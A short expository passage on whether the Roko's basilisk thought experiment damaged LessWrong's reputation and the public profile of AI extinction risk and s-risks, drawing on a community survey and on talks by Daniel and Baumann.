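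The survey offers some support for the complaint, since looking foolish was the danger people most often saw in such arguments. But when the organiser sorted the written complaints about LessWrong's philosophy at its peak, the most common were narrow scholarship, with 20 mentions, and arrogance, with 16, and the basilisk was not near the top. The respondents were connected to the community, though, and outsiders may have been more likely to dismiss its ideas because of the basilisk.

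The basilisk didn't stop people from taking the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Daniel recalled that about ten years before his talk, people had ridiculed that idea or confused it with *The Terminator*. By 2017, although the basilisk had become much more famous, Bill Gates was recommending a book about the risk.

S-risks have remained more obscure, but there are other likely reasons for this. They are unpleasant to think about, most lie far in the future, and there are few obvious ways to prevent them. Nobody has measured how much the basilisk contributed to their obscurity. It may also have introduced s-risks to some people who would otherwise never have heard of them.

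Other vivid examples can cause similar problems. One reader of Daniel's talk lost interest before reaching his definition of s-risks, mainly because they thought generalising from fiction was useless. Baumann, who doesn't mention the basilisk, briefly lists many scenarios instead of describing one in detail, because people tend to treat whichever example comes to mind most easily as typical.
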